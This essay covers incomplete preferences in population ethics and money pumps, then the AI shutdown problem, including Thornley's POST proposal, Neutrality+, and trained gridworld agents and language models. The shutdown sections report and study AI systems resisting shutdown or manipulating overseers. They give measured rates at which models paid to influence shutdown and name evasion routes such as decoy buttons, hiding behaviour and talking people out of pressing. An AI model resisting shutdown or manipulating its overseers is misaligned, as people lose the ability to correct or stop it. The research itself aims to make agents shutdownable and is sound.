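If the neutral range runs from 0 to 10, one population is at least as good as another when its value is at least as high at every neutral level $\nu$ in that range. This ranking uses a utility set with one function for each neutral level. Checking the two ends of the range is enough, because each population's value changes at a constant rate as $\nu$ rises.

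| Population | Members | Value at $\nu = 0$ | Value at $\nu = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| X | 10 people at 101 and 1,000 at 1 | 2,010 | −8,090 |
| Y | 1,010 people at 2 | 2,020 | −8,080 |
| Z | 1,010 people at 3 | 3,030 | −7,070 |

Z is better than Y and Y is better than X, since populations of equal size lose the same amount when $\nu$ rises. W is incomparable with all three, so the rule leaves open whether W is at least as good as Z, as Quality may require, and whether X is at least as good as W. Eckersley's theorem requires both gaps. The rule also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because no population at level 3, however large, is better than W.

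Adding a person can stop the rule from counting a harm to someone else as making the outcome worse. Adding one life at level 5 changes the value by $5 - \nu$, which runs from +5 to −5, so the larger population is incomparable with the original. If someone who already exists also loses 2 units of welfare, the change is $3 - \nu$, which runs from +3 to −7, and the two populations are still incomparable. Without the added person, the loss of 2 would make the outcome worse under every neutral level.

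One new life at level 5 can absorb any loss smaller than 5, and a hundred such lives can absorb any loss smaller than 500. They absorb benefits in the same way. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" and considers it his most serious objection. His example is global warming, which will harm and kill many people but will also change who is born. If enough of the additional lives fall within the neutral range, we can't conclude from the rule that warming is bad overall, which Broome finds incredible.

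Rabinowicz replies that the objection confuses two meanings of "neutral". If adding a person made no difference at all, then adding a person and harming someone would have to be worse than doing neither. But a gap is neutral only in the weaker sense that the addition makes the world neither better nor worse. This doesn't imply that we can ignore the new person when judging a larger change. When two options are incomparable, a small change to one leaves them incomparable, as the artist's pay rise did with Patricia's two careers.

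This reply shows that the rule is coherent, but it doesn't make the verdict easier to accept. A hospital system that may choose any maximal option could still adopt a plan that harms a patient by 2 units and leads to one extra birth at level 5.

Broome's own theory has the same difficulty. In *Cost-benefit analysis and population* (2000), he argues that there is only one neutral level, though it may be very vague. If that level could lie anywhere from 0 to 10, it is indeterminate whether adding the new life and harming someone makes things better or worse. Broome accepts that vagueness is as greedy as incomparability. He replies that he doesn't offer vagueness as an account of neutrality, but he agrees that choosing in practice is just as hard.

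He also objects that incomparability does not belong here. In the usual examples two different values conflict, such as duty to one's country and love for one's family, whereas a larger population contains more of whatever makes lives valuable. Rabinowicz answers that one thing is better than another when we are required to prefer it. Reasonable people can set the neutral level at different points, and so prefer different populations. If these conflicting preferences are all permissible, neither population is better. A designer can adopt this reading and treat the range as the set of neutral levels she is unwilling to rule out.

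Broome also argues that the edges of the range are surely vague, and that vague edges rule out definite incomparability between them. This assumes that if it is unclear whether one thing is better than another, it is also unclear whether the other is better. Erik Carlson offers a counterexample in which two philosophers differ only in that one is a better speaker. If it is unclear whether speaking well counts towards being a good philosopher, it is unclear whether the better speaker is the better philosopher, but clear that she isn't the worse one.

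With a narrower range, from 4 to 6, a new life at level 5 absorbs only losses smaller than 1. But adding people at level 3, whose lives are worth living, then makes the world definitely worse. Adding twenty of them changes the value by between −20 and −60, whereas adding one person in misery at level −10 changes it by between −14 and −16. The rule therefore ranks adding the miserable person higher, which Arrhenius calls a Sadistic Conclusion. The range from 0 to 10 never ranks adding miserable lives above adding lives worth living, but it can leave the two options unranked, as it does with one life at −10 and ten lives at 5. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates* finds the same pattern across a family of views, some of which imply repugnant or sadistic conclusions while others make neutrality implausibly greedy.

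Parfit wanted the gaps in the ordering to fall elsewhere. In 2016 he suggested that two populations may be only "imprecisely equally good" when different values conflict, such as total welfare and the quality of the best things in people's lives. He would allow that X is better than W but deny that levelling everyone down to Y is better than X. Eckersley's theorem implies that a single gap there would not be enough, but Parfit considers a long series of small steps from very happy lives to barely tolerable ones, and he can leave a gap at each step.

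Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, doubts that a conflict of values always exists to justify these gaps. Two populations could contain the same art, friendship and achievement, and differ only in how evenly suffering is distributed. He also shows that one can build each levelling step from smaller trades, in which one of the best-off people loses slightly and many of the worst-off each gain at least as much. He argues that even if one person's gain against another's loss left the ranking undecided, adding more people who gain should eventually settle it.

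## Sequences of choices under incomplete preferences

A hospital system that leaves some plans unranked still has to make many choices. Each choice can be reasonable on its own while the whole sequence leaves the agent worse off. For example, Patricia can't rank an artist's life against a banker's. As before, her two utility functions give art the scores A = (3, 1) and banking the scores B = (1, 3). Let A⁻ = (2.9, 0.9) be an artist's life with slightly lower pay. A⁻ is worse than A, but B is incomparable with both.

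Patricia starts with A. A trader offers to swap it for B, and she may accept because B is not worse than A. He then offers to swap B for A⁻, and she may accept again. She now has A⁻, which is worse than the A she could have kept. If every new offer of art or banking is slightly worse than the last offer of its kind, the two lives stay incomparable and her losses have no limit.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this kind of pump non-forcing, because Patricia's preferences allow each step towards the loss but don't require it. If she decides on each offer by tossing a fair coin, she ends up with A⁻ a quarter of the time. The pump is also a poor scheme for the trader, who may end up just swapping B for A.

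### What the argument assumes

A money pump counts against an agent's preferences only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance. Otherwise, the agent may have lost only because the trader knew more. But an agent that knows the offers in advance can avoid some money pumps by planning.

Suppose an agent has cyclic preferences. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, strongly enough to pay a small fee for each swap. The standard money pump starts the agent with A and offers it C for A, then B for C, then A⁻ (A minus a small fee) for B. An agent that looks ahead knows it would accept the last offer, so accepting B would leave it with A⁻, which it likes less than C. It therefore takes C, refuses B and pays nothing.

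Gustafsson repairs the pump by changing the order of the offers. The agent holds A and is offered A⁻, then B, then C, of which it can accept only one. At the last offer, it would take C over A. Foreseeing this, it would take B at the second offer, because it prefers B to C. It therefore takes A⁻ at the first offer, because it prefers A⁻ to B. Looking ahead now leads the agent to end up with A⁻ when it could have kept A.

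An agent with incomplete preferences can't always firmly predict its later choices by looking ahead. Patricia knows that she could choose either B or A⁻ once she has given up A. Gustafsson assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could keep for free, and that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. On these assumptions, if Patricia accepts both trades, at least one of them is irrational.

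He argues that the mistake is the first trade, in which Patricia gives up A. Under a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. By the second trade, A is out of reach, so Patricia may take A⁻, and the mistake must be the first trade. He adds that what she does later can't affect whether this first choice is rational, so giving up A is irrational even if she then keeps B.

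This leads to a rule of precaution, under which an agent avoids any step that could leave it worse off but could not leave it better off. The rule protects Patricia from the first pump but exposes her to another. Let A⁻⁻ = (2.8, 0.8) and B⁻ = (0.9, 2.9). She holds A and can accept one of four offers, made in the order A⁻, A⁻⁻, B, B⁻. The table works backwards from the last offer.

| Offer | What Patricia does |
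|---|---|
| 4: B⁻ | She may take it or keep A, since the two are incomparable. |
| 3: B | She takes it, because refusing could leave her with B⁻ and can't lead to anything better than B. |
| 2: A⁻⁻ | She may take it or wait for B, since the two are incomparable. |
| 1: A⁻ | She takes it, because refusing could leave her with A⁻⁻ and can't lead to anything better than A⁻. |

Patricia again ends up with A⁻ when she could have kept A, and this time the rule requires it.

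Paying at the start looks excessive, because she could avoid any loss by refusing all four offers. She pays only because she can't rely on herself to refuse the second. Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain how it will break such deadlocks, and replies that his argument makes no assumptions about the agent's beliefs. Certainty would help only if it made any other way of breaking the deadlock irrational, and separability rules that out.

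The dispute is therefore about separability. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson seems to assume that agents have no memory when he argues against cyclic preferences. More exactly, under separability, Patricia can remember A, but the memory can't affect what she may choose.

Gustafsson also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force a mistake in even one possible situation, however unlikely. His argument is about what rationality requires and gives no estimate of how often an agent with incomplete preferences would lose anything in practice.

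### Remembering what was passed up

An agent can avoid the money pump by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Patricia may still swap A for B, but she then refuses to swap B for A⁻. This rule never forces her to act against her preferences, because B is not worse than A⁻.

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) uses this policy to argue that no theorem shows an agent must either act like an expected-utility maximiser or risk following a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another available strategy. This contradicts a common claim in AI safety. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness and does not mention trades or losses. Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but they rest on substantive assumptions, and Thornley thinks a crucial one is probably false. One can still prove a theorem that assumes separability,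 so the practical question is whether a capable AI system would satisfy that assumption.

The policy needs refining when chance is involved. Suppose Patricia gives up A for a coin toss that yields (6, 4) on heads and A⁻ on tails. The toss averages (4.45, 2.45), so it is better than A. But if the coin lands tails, the policy, read literally, forbids the only option she has left.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, avoids this problem by comparing whole plans, each of which specifies a choice for every situation that could arise. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent may follow a plan if it meets two conditions:

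1. No plan that is still available is strictly better.
2. No other plan that meets the first condition was more choiceworthy earlier.

The first condition is ordinary maximality when preferences are transitive. Petersen also allows intransitive preferences, provided that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference. With intransitive preferences, the agent must also discard any plan that ties with one it has already discarded.

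After Patricia has swapped A for B, keeping B and moving to A⁻ both meet the first condition. At the start, however, A was better than A⁻ and nothing was better than B, so the second condition allows only B.

Petersen proves that, in a known decision tree without chance events, an agent that plans with this rule can reach exactly the outcomes that were maximal at the start. As the agent moves through the tree, it loses plans but never gains new ones, so a plan that nothing beat at the start remains unbeaten. The second condition removes plans that have become maximal only because the agent can no longer reach the better ones.

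A similar result holds with chance events if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The agent doesn't need that assumption if it plans backwards and considers separately each way it might later break a deadlock. Petersen shows that this method can still lead to a dominated outcome if the agent applies only the first condition.

The rule makes Patricia's choices depend on the past. If someone offers her B or A⁻, she may take either, but if she has just given up A, she has to take B. This resembles considering sunk costs, but Petersen's rule never leads her to choose something worse than another option now available, which is the usual complaint about sunk costs. It uses the past only to choose between options that her present preferences permit. In this respect Patricia is better off than the robot with an energy limit, which could keep to its original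 plan only by acting against its current ranking.

The practical drawbacks are more serious. The agent has to store its plan, so it can't choose from the current state alone. A copy of the agent that lacks this record can be money-pumped again.

### Acting as if the gaps were filled

Once Patricia has taken B and refused A⁻, an observer could explain her behaviour by saying she prefers banking. Petersen replies that this confuses what she did with what her preferences required, since she could just as well have kept A at the start.

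A complete ranking may also fail to predict Patricia's next choice. She may choose either A⁺ or B when offered A, B and the better-paid artist's life A⁺, and either A⁺ or B⁺ when offered A⁺, B and the better-paid banker's life B⁺. An observer who inferred from the first case that she considers A⁺ and B equally good would wrongly predict that she must choose B⁺ in the second.

In the comments on Petersen's post, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that the agent's actual behavior is what matters for safety. As he understands the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. All the gaps in its preferences would then close before its first action.

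Wentworth is right about any single known decision tree if the agent can choose its plan at random. Every plan that no other plan beats maximises some weighted sum of the agent's utility functions, as in other convex problems. But the agent's preferences don't determine the weights, so it could use different weights in the next tree, and two copies of it could use different weights in the same tree.

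Gaps can also close over time when the agent meets options it had never considered. Suppose Patricia chooses B over A and then receives an unexpected offer of A⁻. She has to refuse it to avoid ending up with something worse than A, the life she gave up. Her earlier choice has therefore settled the comparison between B and A⁻, which her preferences left open.

Petersen proves that this can't happen when the available options are all incomparable with one another and no option anywhere is better than any of them, provided that preferences are transitive and there are no chance events. He also gives a limit on how many gaps can close when options fall into classes, with options comparable if they are in the same class and incomparable if they aren't. In that case, the agent never has to rank the best option in one class against the best in another. Patricia's options don't fall into such classes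 if they include a life worth (0, 0), because it is worse than both art and banking and so comparable with each. The limit therefore doesn't cover utility sets in general.

### A contract that fills the gaps

An agent could avoid relying on memory by accepting only trades that it strictly prefers. This blocks the original pump, but it can also make the agent miss a gain. If Patricia could swap A for B and then B for A⁺, she would refuse the first trade and never get the pay rise.

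In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell use this kind of loss to argue that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and can exchange it for one with a different topping. They trade only if both prefer the new pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with those two.

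Wentworth and Lorell give the utilities but not the odds, so suppose the pair start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. The last two columns show the pair's chance of ending up with each topping.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | With vetoes | With a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4/64 | 1/64 |
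| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14/64 | 17/64 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37/64 | 37/64 |

Under the contract, John gives up his veto on trades from mushroom to anchovy. A random draw at signing decides whether David gives up his veto on trades from anchovy to pepperoni, with a 2/3 probability that he does. The chance of ending up with anchovy is 13/64 if David keeps his veto and 7/64 if he gives it up. The 2/3 probability makes the overall chance 9/64, the same as without a contract.

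The only change is a shift of 3/64 in probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both people prefer. Each person's expected utility rises from about 3.23 to 3.28. Whatever the result of the draw, the pair now act like a single agent that counts David's utility twice and John's once. That agent values mushroom at 4, pepperoni and anchovy at 7 each, and sausage at 12.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract of this kind can help whenever one option is better than another and a third is incomparable with both. If there is no such trio, the remaining gaps behave like ties, and a utility function can describe the agent. They conclude that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximise utility.

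The gain depends on which offers arrive. If nobody ever offers anchovy, for example, the contract changes nothing. Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch and list several further difficulties themselves:

- John and David may not agree on a contract if they expect different offers.
- They ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign. This is odd for two people, though less so if a designer or a training process sets an agent's preferences in advance.
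- If each offer were for a particular swap, they might want a mushroom pizza just to trade it for sausage. The contract would then have to allow for values that change with time and new information.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that the argument covers only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto rule. He agrees that this rule leads to dominated strategies but says other rules don't. An agent that planned ahead under Petersen's rule would never choose the veto policy, because the contract is better on both utility functions. Petersen therefore denies that his agent could gain by committing to a different course of action. Another commenter replied that the agent can't gain because it already makes the trades a contract would arrange.

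In the pizza example, an agent that plans ahead needs no contract, but every plan it is permitted to follow includes some trade that John or David would have vetoed. If it ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, David expects 3.25 and John 3.34. If it puts anchovy above pepperoni instead, David expects 3.44 and John 2.97, so neither plan is better for both. Wentworth and Lorell therefore have a good argument that a far-sighted agent won't let gaps in its preferences block its trades, but not a good argument that its preferences determine how to fill those gaps. This matters for a designer who wants the gaps to affect behaviour, for example to make an agent accept being shut down.

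### Two boxes and a coin

Incomplete preferences can cause trouble even in a single choice. Opaque sweetening, a puzzle by the philosopher Caspar Hare, has the same structure as the pair of gambles that counted against the stronger version of Lederman's Negative Dominance. A coin flip determined which of two closed boxes holds A and which holds B. Someone then adds a bonus to the first box, which raises both of its utilities by 0.1 whatever it contains. Patricia has to choose a box without knowing how the coin landed.

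| | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A⁺ = (3.1, 1.1) | B = (1, 3) |
| Tails | B⁺ = (1.1, 3.1) | A = (3, 1) |
| Average | (2.1, 2.1) | (2, 2) |

The first box has the higher average on both utility functions, but its prize is incomparable with the second box's whether the coin lands heads or tails. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) identify two principles that conflict in this case. Under Stochastic Dominance, Patricia must prefer a gamble that gives her the same chances of better outcomes, so she must prefer the first box. Under Statewise Maximality, she need not prefer one gamble to another if the other is certain not to give her a worse outcome. The second box meets this condition, so she need not prefer the first.

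One argument for Statewise Maximality is that Patricia would have no preference if she knew how the coin had landed, and she already knows this. Francis and Gustafsson reject this argument from full information, along with another based on the primacy of final outcomes, and side with Stochastic Dominance. I think they are right, at least for a designer who uses a utility set. On the first utility function, the first box is better by 2.1 on heads and worse by 1.9 on tails. On the second, it is worse by 1.9 on heads and better by 2.1 on tails. Patricia lacks a preference after either result because the two functions rank the boxes differently, but before the toss both functions give the first box higher expected utility.

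The same conflict arises if Patricia sees the coin before choosing. She could then take B on heads and A on tails, which averages (2, 2) and is worse than taking the first box both times. Thornley's policy allows this plan, because neither B nor A is worse than the life she turns down. Petersen's rule excludes it, because under that rule she compares complete plans from the start. She may still take B on heads, but only if she plans to take B⁺ on tails, and that plan averages (1.05, 3.05). She therefore has to remember what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way, as well as the options she has passed up.

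A defender of Statewise Maximality can reply that B on heads and A on tails never gives Patricia a worse life than the one she turned down. That reply is less convincing if she faces the same choice repeatedly and her utilities add up. Over 100 tosses, always taking the first box has about a 38% chance of giving a higher total on both utility functions than always taking the second. Over 10,000 tosses, this is almost certain. Always taking the second box can never give a higher total on both.

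## Richer preferences as a solution to the shutdown problem

Some designers want the gaps in an agent's preferences to affect what it does. Suppose people can switch off a delivery robot by pressing a button. They want a robot that

- shuts down when someone presses the button,
- doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
- otherwise does its job competently.

Nate Soares and colleagues described the shutdown problem in 2015. It is hard because a robot that values deliveries can usually make more of them by staying on. A bonus for being shut down could make up for the lost deliveries, but if the bonus is too large, the robot will try to get someone to press its shutdown button.

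### Where the theorems use completeness

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that show how general the difficulty is. The first concerns a robot that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. Trying to prevent or cause a press changes only its probability, say from 50% to 10% or 90%. The robot tries to prevent a press if it prefers staying on to shutting down, and tries to cause one if it prefers shutting down.

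The proof assumes that the robot looks one step ahead, has transitive, but not necessarily complete, preferences, and prefers a higher chance of a better result. It also assumes that the robot doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the effects of doing so, a condition Thornley calls Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

This theorem would therefore not apply to a robot with no preference between staying on and shutting down. Thornley's second theorem shows why a useful robot with complete preferences will rarely lack such a preference. If preferences are complete, a lack of preference must be a tie, and any improvement to one option breaks a tie. For example, suppose an agent with complete preferences discovers between 0 and 5 facts, in either a short or a long history, and prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. Each short history can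 tie with at most one long history, so at most 6 of the 36 short-long pairs are ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30.

The third theorem shows that a patient agent will make sacrifices to act on such preferences. Suppose the agent would give up 50 facts today to discover 101 more tomorrow. Completeness requires it to rank a history in which it discovers 50 facts today and 101 tomorrow, written (50, 101), against one in which it discovers 50 today and then shuts down.

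- If (50, 101) is at least as good, then (0, 202) is better than 50 facts and a shutdown. The agent would give up 50 facts today to prevent the shutdown.
- If shutting down is at least as good, it is better than (100, 0). The agent would give up 50 facts today to cause the shutdown.

More patient agents will make larger sacrifices. But if the agent can't rank (50, 101) against 50 facts and a shutdown, neither conclusion follows.

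### Ranking only histories of equal length

Thornley proposes giving up completeness. If a history's length is the time until shutdown, the agent still ranks histories of the same length but has no preference between any two of different lengths. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), using "trajectory" for a history. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 at either length, but all 36 short-long pairs would be gaps. Transitivity survives because no chain of preferences leads from one length to another.

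POST removes the preference that drives the first theorem, but it doesn't by itself keep the agent away from the button, because a gap permits either choice. A utility set shows how much it permits. Start with an ordinary utility function, and let the set contain every function that results from adding one constant to all the short histories and another to all the long ones. A large enough constant can make either length look better, so two lotteries are comparable only if they give each length the same probability. Any attempt to prevent shutdown changes those probabilities. It is therefore incomparable with leaving the button alone, even if it costs the agent most of its facts. (Unless the agent remembers what it has turned down, it is also open to money pumps.)

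The proposal therefore needs a further principle for choices under uncertainty. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that POST and some other conditions imply one, which he calls Neutrality+. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state it as follows. Let $u_l(X)$ be the expected utility of lottery X, given that the history has length $l$. The lottery's score is the total of these utilities over the set $L$ of possible lengths:

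$$S(X) = \sum_{l \in L} u_l(X).$$

When two lotteries have the same finite set of possible lengths, the agent chooses the one with the higher score. The formula does not include the probabilities of those lengths. Cullen and colleagues compare the agent to a person who is certain that they cannot change their chance of dying at each moment.

Suppose tampering with the button costs the delivery robot one parcel, whether or not the tampering works:

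| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Parcels if it shuts down early | Parcels if it stays on | Expected parcels | Neutrality+ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 50% | 10 | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| Prevent | 10% | 9 | 19 | 18 | 28 |
| Cause | 90% | 9 | 19 | 10 | 28 |

An ordinary robot prevents the shutdown because that gives it the most parcels on average. Under Neutrality+, the robot does not tamper with the button because tampering leaves it with one fewer parcel whether it runs for the shorter or the longer time.

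The protection depends on tampering lowering the score. If it didn't, all three actions would score 30 and the robot could choose any of them. If a larger battery delayed shutdown and also made the robot fast enough to deliver 11 parcels in a short history and 21 in a long one, the robot would fit the battery. The principle also doesn't apply when an action makes early shutdown impossible, because the two lotteries then cover different lengths.

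Neutrality+ also violates independence. Suppose plan X delivers 10 parcels if the robot shuts down early and none if it stays on, while plan Y delivers none if it shuts down early and 9 if it stays on. Each plan has an even chance of early shutdown, and X scores 10 while Y scores 9. Now suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the robot carries out its plan or is certain to shut down early with no parcels delivered. With X, only a third of the early shutdowns now follow a delivery of 10 parcels, so the score falls to 3.3. With Y, the score is still 9. The ranking has reversed, so before the toss the robot would plan to choose Y, but like the robot with an energy limit, it would abandon its plan and switch to X if it got the choice.

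### A reward for varying the length

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) introduced a reward for training agents to satisfy POST. They treat an agent as preferring an option if it always chooses that option, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random. The training should therefore produce an agent that picks a trajectory length at random and then does as well as it can within that length.

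The agent moves around a small grid, called a gridworld, and collects coins. It can delay its shutdown by stepping on a button. It repeats the same gridworld many times, and on run $i$ the reward for a coin worth $c$ is

$$r(c) = \lambda^{\,a - (i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of available lengths, $a$ is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the current run's length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by $m$, the most the agent could collect at that length, prevents a long run with valuable coins from earning more than a short run done equally well.

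The exponent is the number of times the agent has chosen a length minus the number of times it would have chosen that length by choosing evenly. Suppose $\lambda = 0.9$, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one in three of its first four runs. Another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9, while a short run multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't take turns. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises the expected total reward over two or more runs chooses each length equally often on average, and collects as much as possible at each length.

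This reward is an ordinary number, so its expected total gives a complete order of policies for the whole series of runs. The gaps appear only in the agent's choices within each run.

### From one gridworld to language models

Thornley and colleagues first tested the reward in a single gridworld, on simple agents that store what they have learned in a table. The agents learned to vary the length and collect the coins available at each length. But an agent trained in only one gridworld could memorise what to do there.

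Cullen and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds, each up to five squares by five, and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, entropy is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. The results below are averages over five training runs with each of two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C.

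| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The new reward made the agents much more neutral, though far from perfectly so, since a neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21. The gain in usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. Agents with the ordinary reward did better in the gridworlds they had trained in, and the researchers suggest that choosing at random kept agents with the new reward from overfitting to those gridworlds.

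A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, was also trained on 400 written versions of the problem. On 1,000 new versions, it delayed shutdown and took the more valuable coin 436 times, and took the less valuable coin without delaying shutdown 564 times. It never chose any of the three worse options. When trained with an ordinary reward, the model delayed shutdown every time. Random choice alone is consistent with either a gap or a tie, but the coin values varied from prompt to prompt. A tie at one pair of values should have become a preference at another, so the results fit a gap better.

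A further test let the model influence a human overseer in order to stay on longer. The new training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%. That is about the rate a coin toss would produce, whereas Neutrality+ requires an agent to refuse every time if influencing the overseer requires giving something up.

A newer version of *Towards shutdownable agents* tests this directly with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training used only choices with guaranteed results. The models then faced 500 gambles in which influencing shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length, as in the example of the robot's lost parcel.

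| Measure | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long history, when results are certain | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the most likely choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

After training, Qwen's probability of accepting a lower score to influence shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30. If the training had merely made Qwen more random, the probability would have moved towards 0.5, so the result suggests that Qwen had learned something like Neutrality+. In control tests, Qwen also favoured influencing shutdown when this raised the score at every length, and was close to indifferent when it left the score unchanged. Llama was reluctant in both cases, so it may have learned a broader aversion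 to influencing shutdown.

A probability of 0.23 is still high for a safety measure. With ten independent opportunities, a model would have about a 92% chance of giving something up to influence shutdown at least once. It would do much better if it always took its most likely option, but then it would no longer choose lengths at random.

Cullen and colleagues intend POST as a safeguard in case an agent learns the wrong goals. They expect it to be easier to teach than good goals, because it is simple and a trainer can easily observe how long an agent ran, but they have not yet tested this. POST does not stop an agent from creating other agents. In a comment on *Towards shutdownable agents*, Thornley accepts that an agent would do so if this looked worthwhile at every trajectory length. He replies that exact copies would inherit the agent's neutrality, and that the agent would not give anything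 up to hide what it was doing in order to avoid an early shutdown.

### The price of neutrality

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that POST makes agents less useful. In his example, a run lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more, enough to collect both coins in the gridworld. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps offer. The neutral agent still gets the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares each run only with other runs of the same length. Thorstad calls this kind of loss in usefulness a "safety tax".

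The loss can be large. If a short run yields 2 coins and a long one yields 1,000, the neutral agent averages 501 out of a possible 1,000. With two equally likely lengths, it always averages at least half of the maximum, but with ten it might average only a tenth.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that agents that satisfy Neutrality+ can be useful in that sense too, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test this. The designers can also avoid much of the loss by deciding how long the agent runs. If they want the 1,000 coins, they can leave the agent on. The loss is harder to avoid when only the agent knows that a longer run would be worthwhile, because the agent has no reason to give up even a little to bring one about.

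### Giving the instruction strict priority

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give up continuity instead. For shutdown, they use a complete order with strict priorities. Their robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences, which it has to learn from the human's choices. They also argue for incomplete preferences, but for a different problem, in which people must choose between answers they can't compare.

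They begin by assuming that the human's preferences about shutdown don't depend on the task, and that her preferences about the task don't depend on shutdown. Utility is then a sum of two parts, one for the task and one for shutdown. Suppose staying on adds $T$ to the task part and $d$ to the shutdown part, where $d$ may be negative. The robot stays on whenever

$$T + d > 0.$$

This condition doesn't depend on the human's instruction, so the robot does the same thing whether she tells it to shut down or to keep working. Adjusting $d$ can change which instruction the robot ignores, but can't make it follow both.

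The value of shutting down must therefore depend on the instruction. Suppose obeying is worth $B$, whatever the instruction is. A robot told to shut down will obey if $B$ is greater than $T$. If obeying is worth 100 parcels and the robot could deliver 101 more by staying on, it stays on. Since no finite $B$ is large enough for every task, Benavoli and colleagues make obedience infinitely more valuable than the task. The robot's utility becomes a ranked list, with obedience first and the task second. By Hausner's theorem, preferences represented by such lists can still satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. Benavoli and colleagues suggest ranking instructions to language models in the same way, with the developer's standing instructions strictly above the user's.

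They conclude that strict priority solves the shutdown problem, but they admit a preference that depends on the instruction is hard to learn from examples of people's choices. The solution works for a robot that has received a clear instruction and can certainly carry it out.

### Unclear instructions and influenced ones

Suppose the robot hears a crackling radio message and thinks there is a 51% chance that it was "shut down" and a 49% chance that it was "keep working". If its first priority is to maximize the probability of obeying, it shuts down, even if that wastes a thousand parcels. If the chance of "shut down" were 49% instead, it would keep working, even with only one parcel left to deliver. Asking for confirmation would help, but the robot would keep asking as long as another check would raise its confidence at all. It would check again to go from 99.0% to 99.1%, however many parcels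 that wasted.

If the designer instead counts only one kind of disobedience, staying on after a request to shut down, the robot shuts down whenever there is any chance it has missed a request. In practice, there is always some chance that it has.

The robot may also be able to influence the instruction. *Human Control* (2023) models the shutdown problem with two decisions by the AI system, one that can affect what the human says and one that comes after she has said it. A strict priority on obedience governs the second decision, but can leave the robot with a motive to manipulate her at the first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she will ask it to shut down, and the robot can reduce this to 10%. If it would obey perfectly either way, the two options tie on obedience. The robot then chooses by the number of parcels, so it makes the request less likely.

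Imperfect obedience makes this worse. If the shutdown mechanism fails once in a thousand times, leaving the human alone gives a 0.05% chance of disobedience, while trying to prevent a shutdown request reduces it to 0.01%. The robot will give up any number of parcels to make her less likely to ask.

The designer could add a higher priority of never influencing the instruction. The robot would then care about tampering in itself, which violates an assumption of Thornley's first theorem. Thornley thinks designers can't rely on training this aversion into an agent, because it might be too weak or too narrow. An unusually good opportunity could outweigh a weak aversion, and an agent that has learned not to block the button could still build a decoy button, hide its behaviour or talk people out of pressing the real one.

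An infinite gap removes the first worry, at least in theory, but not the second. It also makes the definition of influence matter a great deal. For example, if the robot reports a damaged parcel, the human may become slightly more likely to switch the robot off. The robot would have to keep quiet under a strict ban on changing that probability, but under Neutrality+ it would report the damage if doing so improved its work at every length.

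### Preferences that respond to a request

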